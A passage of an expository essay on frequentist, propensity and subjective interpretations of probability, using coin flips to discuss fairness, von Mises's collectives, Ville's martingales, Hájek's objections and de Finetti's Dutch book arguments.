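# Frequentist and subjective interpretations of probability, and what a sequence of coin flips shows about fairness

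## What it means to call a coin fair

In probability theory and statistics, a fair coin is one that has probability 1/2 of landing heads on each flip, regardless of the results of other flips. Mathematicians agree on how to calculate with this definition, but they and philosophers disagree about what "probability" refers to. Frequentists say it refers to how often the coin lands heads over many flips. Subjectivists, often called Bayesians, say it refers to how strongly a person believes the coin will land heads. Others say it is a physical feature of the coin and the way it is flipped, which philosophers call chance, and which exists regardless of what anyone believes or how few flips take place. The choice of interpretation affects what a record of flips can show, because frequencies, beliefs and physical features have to be checked in different ways.

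### A coin under a hand

The three accounts differ once the coin has landed. In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (Scientific American, 2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter imagines flipping a coin, peeking at it, covering it up and asking somebody, "What's your probability it's heads now?" Before the flip, people happily answer "50–50". Afterwards, he expects most to hesitate and then grudgingly repeat it. The word "your" matters because "your" probability might differ from "the" probability.

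To a strict frequentist, the next flip of a fair coin has probability 1/2 of heads, but a coin already flipped and hidden under a hand has probability 0 or 1, and only someone who has peeked can tell which. The statistician Jerzy Neyman explained in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) that a quantity can be unknown without being random. He did not know the thousandth decimal of pi, but its value is fixed, so the probability that it is a 7 is either 0 or 1. A digit drawn at random from the expansion of pi can have a probability between 0 and 1 of being a 7, because the result of the draw varies. Neyman thought it useless to assign probabilities to fixed quantities, since an equation or an inequality expresses the same thing more simply.

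Lee (2026) argues against that rule from within frequentism in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*. A patient tests positive for flu. The test catches 75% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of people without flu, and 10% of patients in the area have it. Of every 1,000 such patients, 75 have flu and test positive, and 18 test positive without having it, so about 81% of those who test positive (75 of 93) have flu. This patient either has flu or does not, just as the coin is either heads or tails, but a doctor who stopped there would get no use out of the test. Lee argues that the 81% and the unknown 0 or 1 belong to the same probability model and differ only in how much information the calculation takes as given.

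*Confidence as Forecast* (Lee, 2026), a companion paper, adds an argument from scoring that carries over easily to coins. The score is the squared distance between the stated probability of heads and the result, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 1/2 about every covered coin scores 1/4 each time. Someone who always says 1 scores 0 on heads and 1 on tails, which averages 1/2 if the coins are fair. So 1/2 is the best single number to report over many such coins. Neyman could have accepted this while denying that 1/2 is a property of this particular coin, because the second claim does not follow from the first.

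People who believe in physical chance hold that an event's chance depends on the time. In his 1980 essay *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, 78% at 11:45, and 100% from 11:49, when the walker gets there. "What's past is no longer chancy," Lewis writes. Likewise, the covered coin's chance of heads was 1/2 just before the flip and is 0 or 1 now. This change is easy to miss because people who mention the chance of heads without giving a time usually mean the chance at the start.

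Once the coin has landed under the hand, how strongly someone should believe in heads can therefore differ from the chance of heads before the flip. Someone who has not looked and has heard nothing should still believe in heads to degree 1/2, because that was the chance. Someone who hears from a fairly reliable witness that the coin fell heads should be nearly certain of it, while remaining just as sure that the chance before the flip was 50%. But if the laws of physics and the state of the hand and coin settle each result in advance, then on one view the chance of heads was 0 or 1 all along. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* contrasts this view with its rival.

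Subjectivists can explain the covered coin most easily. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explanation that favours their view, places the uncertainty in the person, so "50%" expresses ignorance and a readiness to bet on heads at even odds. The onlookers learned nothing from the landing, so their probability stays at 1/2. The person who peeked has a probability of 0 or 1. Two people can therefore give the same coin different probabilities without either making a mistake.

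On the subjective interpretation, "this coin has a 50% probability of heads" no longer looks like a remark about the coin. In *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, Bostrom considers a speaker, Lisa, who says this. She may only be reporting her own confidence, but she may well mean that the situation itself makes the probability of heads 50%. A subjectivist needs to explain that stronger claim.

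### The standard model

Frequentists and subjectivists calculate with much the same mathematics. Each flip has one of two outcomes, H or T, ignoring landings on the edge. An outcome sequence lists the results of a series of flips in order, such as HTHHT. Probabilities obey the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lays out. Under these axioms, no probability is negative, the probability that some possible outcome occurs is 1, and if two outcomes exclude each other, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. Work on infinite sequences usually needs a stronger addition rule that covers infinitely many mutually exclusive outcomes, though some writers dispute this rule.

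Write p for the probability of heads on each flip. The axioms then make the probability of tails 1 − p, but they do not supply p, and any value from 0 to 1 satisfies them. The model's other assumption is independence: the result of one flip does not change the probabilities for another. Independence lets us multiply. The probability of HTHHT is p × (1 − p) × p × p × (1 − p), and in general an outcome sequence with k heads and n − k tails in a stated order has probability

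p^k(1 − p)^(n − k).

The probability that a fair coin produces HTHHT is 1/32, or about 0.031, the same as for any other sequence of five flips. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the probability of HTHHT is about 0.035. HTHHT is one of ten orders in which five flips can give three heads, so the probability that a fair coin gives exactly three heads is 10/32.

In this model, a coin is fair only if p = 1/2 and the flips are independent. Suppose a machine alternates strictly between heads and tails, and its first result is equally likely to be either. Each result, taken alone, has probability 1/2 of heads. But the machine is not a fair coin, because its results are not independent: any one of them determines all the others.

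Relative frequency, chance and credence are easy to confuse because all three lie between 0 and 1. Relative frequency is the number of heads divided by the number of flips, so in HTHHT it is 3/5. Chance is probability taken as a feature of the world. When a physicist puts the probability that a radium atom decays within a year at roughly 0.0004, the figure is meant to describe the atom, and would be wrong if the atom were different. Credence is a person's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Lewis gives the example of someone who believes to degree 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%. That person's credence in heads should be the weighted average, 62%, although the chance is not 62% on any of the three hypotheses.

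Likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis. For HTHHT, the likelihood of p = 1/2 is 0.031 and that of p = 0.6 is 0.035, so the five flips slightly favour the second hypothesis. A likelihood is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the likelihoods of rival hypotheses need not add up to 1. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, calls "fair" a simple hypothesis and "biased" a composite one, because "fair" specifies one value of p while "biased" covers every other value between 0 and 1. "Biased" therefore has no single likelihood until somebody decides how to weigh those values.

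To get from likelihoods to the probability of a hypothesis one needs Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, and therefore

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data).

Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin in talks to show that the audience's initial "50–50" depended on trusting the speaker. Suppose a spectator starts with a credence of 1/10 that the coin has two heads and 9/10 that it is fair, and then sees it land heads. The probability that the coin has two heads and lands heads is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the probability that it is fair and lands heads is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The spectator's credence in two heads therefore rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%, whereas tails would have reduced it to zero.

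### Four things "fair" can mean

Someone who calls a coin fair may mean that it is an even disc with two distinct faces and its weight in the middle. The oldest definition of probability, which Laplace made famous, starts from this kind of symmetry. It defines the probability of an event as the fraction of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so heads has a probability of one half. This definition is hard to apply to a coin with a 0.6 bias towards heads, because the coin still has two sides and there is no obvious set of ten equally possible cases of which six are heads (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

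Symmetry is also a property of the coin alone, but the result depends on how the coin is tossed too. A person can set a perfectly even coin on the table heads up. Neyman remarked in 1937 that if we toss any coin many times, the frequency of heads will very probably fail to approach 1/2, and that to get 1/2 we need both a well-balanced coin and a suitable method of tossing. Lewis likewise treats "the coin is fair" as shorthand for saying that the whole arrangement of coin, tosser, landing surface, air and surroundings is fair.

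"Fair" can also mean that heads comes up half the time, either in the actual flips or in some longer run that might have occurred. Or it can mean that the chance of heads is 1/2 on each flip. These claims seem different, because a coin with a 1/2 chance of heads can land heads nine times in ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* points out that a fair coin can produce any sequence, and that chance belongs to the process of tossing, not to the result. A coin tossed once that lands tails may still have had a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Frequentists who define probability by frequency have to reject or reinterpret this description.

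Last, "fair" may express a credence of 1/2. Suppose a friend has a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and picks one without showing it. With no hint as to which it is, a credence of 1/2 in heads is reasonable for the first flip. In every other sense the coin is as unfair as a coin can be: its faces match, and its frequency and chance of heads are both 0 or both 1. The first flip reveals which coin it is, so the credence in heads for the second flip becomes 0 or 1. Someone who thinks a coin is fair in the sense of the standard model would instead keep a credence of 1/2 for the second flip, whatever the first one showed.

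Of the four, chance is the hardest to pin down. We can measure symmetry, count frequencies, and infer a person's credence from the bets they will take. One answer is that a chance is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result. Charles Sanders Peirce had the idea by 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be", something like a man's habit. Karl Popper developed it in the 1950s to replace the frequency view he had held before, and he attributed the tendency to the experimental arrangement (Rosenthal 2006, *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*). In some versions, a fair coin's propensity is a tendency to produce heads about half the time in a long series, while in others it is a tendency of strength 1/2 to produce heads on a particular flip. The second kind makes sense of a coin flipped only once, but leaves it unclear why such tendencies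 should show up as frequencies.

Critics reply that naming a tendency does not explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock complains that the word "propensity" does little to indicate what the property is, and Elliott Sober compares this kind of explanation to that of the doctor in Molière who says opium causes sleep by its "dormitive virtue". Hitchcock also rejects the analogy with electric charge. Physicists learned from experiments that like charges repel, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether propensities add up as probabilities must.

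This objection is good against anyone who uses a propensity of 1/2 to explain why about half the flips land heads, but weaker against someone who only wants a name for whatever in the set-up ought to guide our expectations. Lewis thought of chance in roughly the second way. He held that we have the concept, that science needs it, and that if philosophers cannot understand it, "so much the worse for us".

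### Interpretations of probability and schools of statistics

"Frequentist" and "Bayesian" are also names for two schools of statistics, which causes a good deal of confusion. An interpretation is an account of what probability is, while a school of statistics is a set of methods for learning from data. Statisticians judge frequentist methods by how often they would lead to error in repeated use. Bayesian methods start with probabilities for the hypotheses and revise them by Bayes' theorem. People who favor one interpretation tend to favor the matching methods, but neither choice requires the other.

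In 1937 Neyman defined probability as a ratio of measures, the size of the set of objects with some property divided by the size of the whole set, rather than as a frequency. He connected this definition to frequencies through the empirical fact that people can build experiments whose long-run results come close to the calculated values. He wrote that the applications of the mathematics depended on this fact but the mathematics itself did not. He also thought that several theories of probability could be legitimate even where they contradicted each other, just as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry are both legitimate.

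Neyman accepted Bayes' theorem, but he objected to giving a starting probability to a quantity that is fixed and unknown, like the p of the only coin on the table. If someone instead draws a coin at random from a box in which one coin in ten has two heads, the starting figure of 1/10 is itself a probability in a repeatable experiment, so a frequentist can apply the theorem. Subjectivists may also want to know how often a test would wrongly call a fair coin unfair, and they can calculate this from the standard model. Arbital, though sympathetic to the subjective view, tells readers to use whichever statistical tool works best, whatever camp it comes from.

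People can debate what fairness is without first choosing a statistical method. The debate is about whether a coin's fairness determines anything about how its flips turn out, whether all of its flips together would settle whether it was fair, and, if they would not, how a few hundred of them can be evidence about its fairness.

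## Fairness as a long-run frequency

The most direct way to connect a coin's fairness with its flips is to define its probability of heads as the relative frequency with which it lands heads. Finite frequentists count only the flips that take place, while hypothetical frequentists use the value at which the relative frequency would settle if the coin were flipped forever.

### Counting the flips that happen

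Finite frequentism goes back to the English logician John Venn. In 1876, discussing the proportions of boys and girls among births, he concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". On this view, if a coin is only ever flipped five times and lands HTHHT, its probability of landing heads is 3/5. Laplace's older definition was also a ratio, but it counted possible cases rather than actual ones.

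The view appeals to empiricists, who want scientific terms to refer to observable things. Anyone with the record of flips can work out the probability without believing in a hidden tendency inside the coin. The view also fits laboratory practice. Vervoort (2026) points out in *A unified interpretation of probability* that scientists always measure and check probabilities as relative frequencies, even when a theory such as quantum mechanics predicts them from a formula.

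In *"Mises Redux" — Redux* (1996), the philosopher Alan Hájek gave fifteen arguments against defining probability as the relative frequency in actual trials, and his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies several objections to coins. Under this definition, a coin that is flipped once and then lost has a probability of heads of 0 or 1, however well balanced it was. Two flips allow only 0, 1/2 and 1. A coin flipped an odd number of times is unfair by definition, because it cannot land heads on exactly half the flips. A coin that nobody flips has no probability of heads, although a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. And because n flips can only give multiples of 1/n, no probability can be an irrational number such as 1/√2, but quantum physics needs irrational probabilities.

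Longer records help less than one might expect. In the standard model, a fair coin has only about one chance in 1,250 of landing heads exactly 500,000 times in a million flips, so a finite frequentist has to call nearly every such coin slightly biased. One can also treat a thousand flips as a single trial of a thousand-flip experiment. That experiment has happened once, so the finite frequentist has to give its actual result a probability of 1.

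The definition also produces probabilities where there seem to be none. Hájek considers a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that Hájek has a probability of 1/2 of being under seven feet tall. The definition does not distinguish probabilities from ratios that are only tallies.

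A finite frequentist could call a coin with 500,200 heads in a million flips "very slightly biased" with little harm. The coin flipped only once is a harder case, because people want to be able to say that its record was misleading, just as they say a thermometer gave a wrong reading. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, quotes Hájek's verdict that finite frequentism is "good methodology, bad analysis". Counting flips is a good way to estimate a probability, but if the probability is defined as the frequency in those flips, the estimate cannot be wrong.

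### Flips without end

Hypothetical frequentists define the probability of heads as the limiting relative frequency there would be if the flips went on forever, so the relative frequency in an actual record can differ from the probability. The relative frequency has the limit p if, for any margin, however small, there is a flip after which it stays within that margin of p. In the sequence HTHTHT…, for example, the relative frequency of heads is exactly 1/2 after an even number of flips and too high by 1/(2n) after an odd number n, so from the fiftieth flip on it is always less than 0.01 away from 1/2.

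If probability is the limiting frequency of heads in a hypothetical infinite sequence of flips, a coin can have a probability of 1/2 even if it is flipped only once or never. It can also be fair after an odd number of flips, when exactly half of them cannot be heads. The probability can be irrational, unlike the frequency in any finite number of flips. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten flips can still be fair, because the frequency could settle at 1/2 if the flips continued.

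In some infinite sequences, however, the relative frequency of heads never approaches a limit. One example is a head followed by two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The relative frequency keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Hans Reichenbach, a leading twentieth-century frequentist, excluded such sequences, and the mathematician Richard von Mises excluded many others as well.

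### Von Mises's collectives

Von Mises wanted probability theory to be the science of repeatable random experiments, as geometry is the science of space. In 1919 he proposed that its subject be the "collective", an infinite sequence of results that independent trials might plausibly produce. Bienvenu and Shen (2018), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, set out his two conditions for a sequence of flips of a coin, fair or biased. The relative frequency of heads must have a limit, and that limit must stay the same in any infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule, which decides whether to include each flip using only the results before it.

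A rule may therefore pick the prime-numbered flips, or the flips right after a head. It may not pick the flips that land heads, because that would require knowing a flip's result before deciding whether to include it. Von Mises thought casinos confirmed the condition. Thousands of people have invented systems for choosing when to bet, and all these systems have failed in the long run.

The second condition excludes the sequence HTHTHT…, even though its relative frequency of heads converges to 1/2. If we select only the flips that come right after a head, they are all tails, so the relative frequency of heads among them is 0. A machine that alternates this way is not a fair coin in the standard model either, because its results are not independent.

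In general, the second condition does for von Mises what independence does in the standard model. Suppose a collective has the limit 1/2. Half the flips are heads, and the flips that follow a head must also be heads half the time, so a quarter of all neighbouring pairs are HH, which matches the multiplication rule's 1/2 × 1/2. Von Mises saw the rest of probability theory as calculations that start with one collective and find the limits in another. One of his examples cuts a sequence into groups of three flips and replaces each group with its majority result. If the original limit for heads is p, the new one is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so a limit of 0.6 becomes 0.648, while 1/2 stays at 1/2.

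If every selection rule counts, the only collectives are those with a limit of 0 or 1. A rule may pick flips by their position, and for any sequence with infinitely many heads, some set of positions contains all the heads and nothing else. A rule that picks those positions selects only heads, even though it doesn't use any results. Von Mises therefore had to restrict the rules. In the 1930s, the mathematician Abraham Wald showed that for any list of rules, even an infinite one, and any limit between 0 and 1, there are sequences that pass every rule on the list.

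A single rule, "pick the flips that come straight after a head", is enough to illustrate Wald's method. The rule divides the flips into two groups, those it picks and those it leaves, and the method alternates heads and tails within each group, starting with heads. The first flip follows nothing, so it is left out and gets H. The second follows a head, so it is the first one picked and also gets H. The third follows a head too and gets T, the fourth follows a tail and gets T, and the result is HHTTHHTT…. The frequency of heads tends to 1/2 both in the whole sequence and among the flips that come after a head. The sequence fails other rules, such as "pick every fourth flip", which picks only tails, but one can add those rules to the list and divide the flips into more groups.

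Wald left open which list of rules to use. In 1940 Alonzo Church, one of the founders of the theory of computation, proposed that it should contain every rule a computer program could carry out. This is a natural choice because a gambler cannot follow a system that nobody can compute. The list also excludes the rule that picks all the heads by position, unless a program can generate those positions. Because every program is a finite text, all the programs fit on a single infinite list, so Wald's theorem guarantees that Church's collectives exist.

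### Ville's objection

The French mathematician Jean Ville found that some of these collectives still do not look random. For any list of rules, including Church's, there is a sequence with the limit 1/2 that passes them all and in which heads never fall behind tails. As Bienvenu and Shen observe, Wald's method already produces such sequences. Each group of flips alternates and begins with heads, so tails never lead in any group and therefore never lead overall. In HHTTHHTT…, for instance, the lead of heads runs 1, 2, 1, 0 and then repeats.

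With a fair coin, the probability that heads will never fall behind is zero, and a gambler who knew that it would happen could get rich. In a sequence of Ville's kind that passes all of Church's rules, the lead of heads must grow without limit. Otherwise, there would be a lowest value to which the lead kept returning, and from some point on every flip made at that value would land heads. A simple rule could pick out those flips, so the sequence would fail one of Church's rules. A gambler who starts with one dollar and bets one dollar on heads every time always has one dollar plus the current lead, and so never goes into debt and eventually passes any sum. Von Mises's conditions allow this because they only require the average winnings per flip to shrink to zero, which happens here because the lead grows more slowly than the number of flips.

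Ville proposed a stricter test. The gambler has a fixed starting sum, may stake any part of it on either side, and may not borrow. If the capital after a record x is m(x), fair odds require

m(x) = (m(xH) + m(xT))/2,

where xH and xT are the same record with a head or a tail added. Ville used the name martingale for a function m of this kind, which describes a betting strategy. A sequence passes if no strategy on the list makes the gambler's capital grow beyond all bounds. For any selection rule there is a martingale that wins against every sequence the rule would exclude, so the new test can exclude everything the old one did and Ville's sequences too. Not everyone saw the need for it at the time: the probabilist William Feller wrote in a review that Ville had changed the definition for unfathomable reasons. Later mathematicians took martingales up, and they are one route to the stricter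 definition of randomness that Per Martin-Löf gave in the 1960s.

### Hájek against the infinite sequence

A frequentist can accept Ville's objection and use martingales in place of selection rules. Hájek, however, objects to basing probability on an imaginary infinite sequence at all. In 2009 he published fifteen arguments against this view, which is called hypothetical frequentism.

One objection is that observations give no evidence about a limit, because any finite record of flips is compatible with any limit. If a coin landed heads a million times and then alternated for ever, its frequency of heads would have a limit of 1/2, but if it landed evenly for a million flips and then heads for ever, the limit would be 1.

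The usual reply is that limits are idealisations, which physicists use all the time. Vervoort compares the electric field, which textbooks define by the force that would act on a tiny charge placed at a given point. Nobody rejects electromagnetism because there is no charge there. Vervoort regards the claim that relative frequencies settle down as an empirical hypothesis, which experiments have confirmed as strongly as any in science. This is a fair answer to the complaint about finite records, because the same complaint applies to all induction, and a million measurements of a magnetic field do not logically constrain the next one either.

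The reply works less well against another of Hájek's objections, that there may be no fact about how the imaginary flips would land. For a coin that has been flipped once to be flipped infinitely many times, it would have to last for ever without wearing out, with an endless supply of people to flip it, and that might require different laws of nature. Even if we allow all this, the sequence could continue in countless ways if each flip really could go either way, and nothing in the actual world determines which of them would happen. In the electric field case, by contrast, the laws of physics determine what force would act on the absent charge.

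Steeger suggests treating hypothetical frequencies as approximations. An approximation can be useful even if no infinite sequence exists, but it must approximate something. If that is the relative frequency of the actual flips, the coin flipped only once is a problem again. If it is the coin's chance of heads, then probability is not a frequency.

The possible continuations do not all have the same limit, so a frequentist who might answer that it does not matter which one we take would be wrong. A fair coin could land heads on every flip for ever, and its limiting relative frequency of heads would then be 1, although its chance of heads was 1/2 each time. Von Mises's conditions do not exclude this sequence, because any selection from it also consists entirely of heads, so it would count as a collective in which heads has probability 1.

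Pruss (2012), in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, thinks that a frequentist can accept the possibility of failure where it has probability zero, as it does here. The laws of large numbers give probability 1 to the sequences whose limit is 1/2. But a frequentist has to mean a frequency by "probability zero", which would be the limiting proportion of failures in an endless series of endless sequences. That series could also fail to have the right limit, again with probability zero. Someone who already believes in chance can accept Pruss's answer, but it doesn't help define chance by frequency, because it relies on the notion being defined.

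Hájek also points out that a limit depends on the order of the results. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. If one lists them instead as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the limit for even numbers is 1/4, although the list leaves no number out. Likewise, if the frequency of heads in an infinite sequence of flips has a limit of 1/2, reordering the flips can produce any limit from 0 to 1.

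Hájek's example of a train shows that this is more than a mathematical trick. Someone flips a coin on a train that moves back and forth along a west–east track, and every three flips land H, H and T, in that order. The first three flips happen at kilometres 1, 3 and 2 from the western end, the next three at kilometres 5, 7 and 4, and the three after that at kilometres 9, 11 and 6. If this pattern continues for ever, the results in order of time are HHTHHTHHT…, and the limit for heads is 2/3. In order of position from west to east, the results are HTHTHT…, and the limit is 1/2. Both are natural ways to order the same flips, so it is unclear which limit is the probability.

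Vervoort answers that the probability is the limit in order of time, because frequentists attribute probabilities to experiments, whose results follow one another in time, and adds that the example is contrived, since such regular results must have a cause. The second point is stronger, because in the example where a flip takes place depends on how it lands. If place and result were independent, any order fixed in advance would give the same limit with probability 1. The train example therefore gives little reason to expect that a real coin has two probabilities. It does show that the results alone do not determine a limit, and ordering them by time does not help when a large number of coins are thrown at once.

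Limiting relative frequencies also break some of the mathematical rules of probability. Suppose an experiment gives the result 1 on the first trial, 2 on the second, and so on. Each number comes up only once, so its limiting relative frequency is 0. Since every trial produces some number, the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0. Or suppose we flip two coins together repeatedly. The first alternates between heads and tails, and the second matches it for two flips, does the opposite for four, matches it for eight, and so on. For each coin, the relative frequency of heads approaches 1/2, but the relative frequency of "both heads" has no limit.

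Pruss proposes a repair for experiments with numerical results. He takes limiting frequencies only for intervals, such as "between 2 and 3", and requires them to match an ordinary probability function, which then fixes all the other probabilities. The resulting probabilities obey Kolmogorov's axioms. Each sequence yields at most one set of them, and some sequences, such as 1, 2, 3, …, yield none. Pruss admits that the special treatment of intervals is the big philosophical problem. His repair meets the mathematical objections, but the probabilities are unique only for a given ordering of the sequence, so the train example remains an objection. The repair also doesn't settle how unmade flips would land.

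Hájek tried a repair, "hyper-hypothetical frequentism", which replaces the infinite sequence with a hyperfinite one. Nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, supplies a number N that is greater than every ordinary whole number but otherwise behaves like one. A sequence of N flips has a last member, so the relative frequency of heads is the number of heads divided by N. This ratio always exists, and reordering the flips does not change it. Hájek still rejected this version and called the prospects for frequentism dim. The N flips are also imaginary, there is still no fact about how they would land, and a fair coin could still land heads on all of them.

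### Frequencies within a margin

Vervoort's own proposal, from September 2026, defines probability through frequencies without infinite collectives. An outcome has a probability, within a precision δ, only if people can repeat the experiment under the same conditions often enough for the relative frequency to settle within δ of some number. The probability is then the relative frequency in that long series. For n repetitions, the precision is typically about 1/√n, so 10,000 flips give the probability of heads to within about 0.01. Under this definition, a coin that lands heads 5,000 times in 10,001 flips doesn't count as biased merely because the number of flips is odd, and an irrational probability is no harder to approximate than any other physical quantity.

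The difficulty is in the word "settle". Arithmetic alone makes a relative frequency change more and more slowly. After a thousand flips, ten more cannot move it by as much as 0.01. If settling means only that the ratio has stopped moving much so far, many badly behaved sequences will qualify, including the one with ever longer runs of heads and tails. If it means that the ratio would stay stable over further flips, then the definition again depends on flips nobody has made, though not infinitely many of them. Vervoort accepts this, and holds that a probability exists even if nobody ever does the experiment, as long as the experiment is possible. This avoids the problem of the infinitely durable coin, but a fair coin could still land heads 10,000 times in a row.

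Vervoort also drops von Mises's selection rules, citing a proof by the philosopher Donald Gillies that settled frequencies are enough to derive Kolmogorov's axioms. But a settled frequency of 1/2 doesn't establish fairness, because a machine that alternates between heads and tails has one too. Vervoort would say that genuine randomness also requires unpredictability, and that someone who sees each result before predicting the next is doing a different experiment, in which the probabilities are 0 and 1. But we can't find out whether a coin is like the machine without checking how often heads follows heads and how often it follows tails, which is what selection rules were for.

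### Reference classes and single flips

A frequency is always measured within some set of trials, and most events belong to many sets. Hájek asks about his probability of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the proportion who reach 80 will differ among these groups. Philosophers call the problem of which group to use the reference class problem. It also applies to coins. Tomorrow's flip will belong to the flips of this coin, the flips by this person, and the flips that start with heads facing up, and the frequency of heads may differ among these sets.

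Von Mises accepted that probabilities exist only relative to a collective. Vervoort ties them to a fully described experiment, which for a coin would include the coin, the hand that throws it and the surface it lands on. This settles which frequency to use, as long as we can tell when two flips belong to the same experiment. Vervoort's test is to treat conditions as the same if they produce stable frequencies, and to look for a change in the conditions if the frequencies drift. Experimenters do work this way, but the test makes it very hard to refute the claim that frequencies settle under constant conditions, because any drift will count as evidence that the conditions were not constant.

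Neither von Mises nor Vervoort gives a probability to a single event. Von Mises wrote that "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know the person's health in detail. Hájek replies that, because collectives are infinite, the phrase should have no meaning for a million people either, or for anything else in the real world. Vervoort's margins avoid this objection, since a million flips are plenty for a probability within a stated precision, but they do not help with a single flip. For Vervoort, saying that a particular atom has a certain probability of decaying, or that a particular die has a certain probability of showing a six, is only a metaphor for what happens in many repetitions.

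Von Mises's view is stricter than the frequentist view of the covered coin, under which the next flip of a fair coin has a probability of 1/2 before it lands. Von Mises could tell a gambler how a bet on heads would do over a long series of flips, but he could give no probability for a single flip. Someone offered a bet on one flip would still have to decide how confident to be that the coin will land heads.

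## Fairness as a degree of belief

For subjectivists, the probability of heads is a person's degree of belief that the coin will land heads, so it applies to a single flip as easily as to a million. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, set out the theory in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926 and which appeared in 1931, the year after he died at 26. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the theory independently, and later said that he had a complete account of it by April 1928.

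De Finetti thought probability could describe uncertainty about anything. In a 1974 preface, quoted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he mentions an unforeseeable future, an unnoticed past, and things we could work out but won't make the effort to. On his view, a coin in the air, a coin under a hand and the thousandth decimal of pi can all have probabilities between 0 and 1. Neyman allowed such probabilities only for the coin in the air.

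### Prices for bets

Treating credences as numbers requires a way to measure them. Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, rather than by the strength of the feeling that accompanies it, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He thought betting was a sound test. He wrote that we are betting all our lives, and that whoever goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

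De Finetti defined your credence in heads as the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. In *The subjective theory*, the philosopher Donald Gillies describes the measurement as an experiment. A psychologist asks Mr B to name a price, and only afterwards decides how large the bet will be and which of them will buy it. Mr B would name a low price if he knew he would be the buyer, and a high one if he knew he would be the seller. Since he doesn't know which he will be, he does best to name his actual credence. If his credence is 0.50 and he says 0.60, he may have to buy at 0.60 a bet he values at 0.50.

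Money is an awkward unit for measuring belief, because people fear large losses and, as Ramsey said, don't care about trivial ones. Gillies thinks we can usually find a suitable stake between the two. De Finetti had his students post prices on Italian football matches, and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football.

Ramsey avoided money by starting with something very like a fair coin. Suppose you would rather win a holiday than a bicycle, and don't care for its own sake how the coin lands. You may choose between two gambles: the holiday on heads and the bicycle on tails, or the reverse. If you have no preference, your credence in heads is 1/2. From such even gambles Ramsey built a scale of utility, a measure of how much a person wants things, and used it to define every other credence. If you are indifferent between getting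 A for certain and a gamble that gives B if some event happens and C if it doesn't, then your credence in the event is

(u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u is utility. Gillies doubts that anyone can measure utility well enough for this, and prefers small bets in cash.

### Dutch books

Nothing so far prevents a person from naming absurd prices. Suppose someone will pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, and 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 on tails. A bookmaker sells them both bets for 1.20. Whichever way the coin lands, the bookmaker pays out 1 and the customer loses 0.20. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.40, the bookmaker buys both bets from the customer for 0.80 and collects 1, so the customer loses 0.20 again. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book, and the customer can rule one out here only by naming two prices that add up to 1.

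A similar argument supports the multiplication rule, using bets that are called off if a condition fails. Suppose a person's price is 0.50 for heads on the first flip, 0.25 for two heads in a row, and 0.60 for heads on the second flip, with the last bet refunded if the first flip is tails. By the multiplication rule, the bet on two heads should cost 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. A bookmaker can exploit the difference by buying the bet on two heads from the person for 0.25, selling them the conditional bet for 0.60, and selling them a bet that pays 0.60 if the first flip is heads for 0.30. If the first flip is tails, the conditional bet is refunded, and the person loses 0.05 because they received 0.25 and paid 0.30. They also lose 0.05 if the flips are HH or HT.

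De Finetti called prices coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The Ramsey–De Finetti theorem, as Gillies calls it, states that prices are coherent if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. The "if" half, known as the converse theorem, matters as much as the "only if" half, because obeying the axioms would be no protection if all prices were open to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved versions of the converse theorem in 1955. To prove it for one flip, let the prices be h for heads and 1 − h for tails, and let the bookmaker sell bets that pay S on heads and R on tails. The bookmaker gains (1 − h)(R − S) if the coin lands heads and h(S − R) if it lands tails. For any S and R, these gains can't both be positive.

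The theorem covers finite sets of bets. De Finetti rejected the stronger addition rule for infinitely many outcomes, partly because nobody can place infinitely many bets.

### Does a sure loss make a belief irrational?

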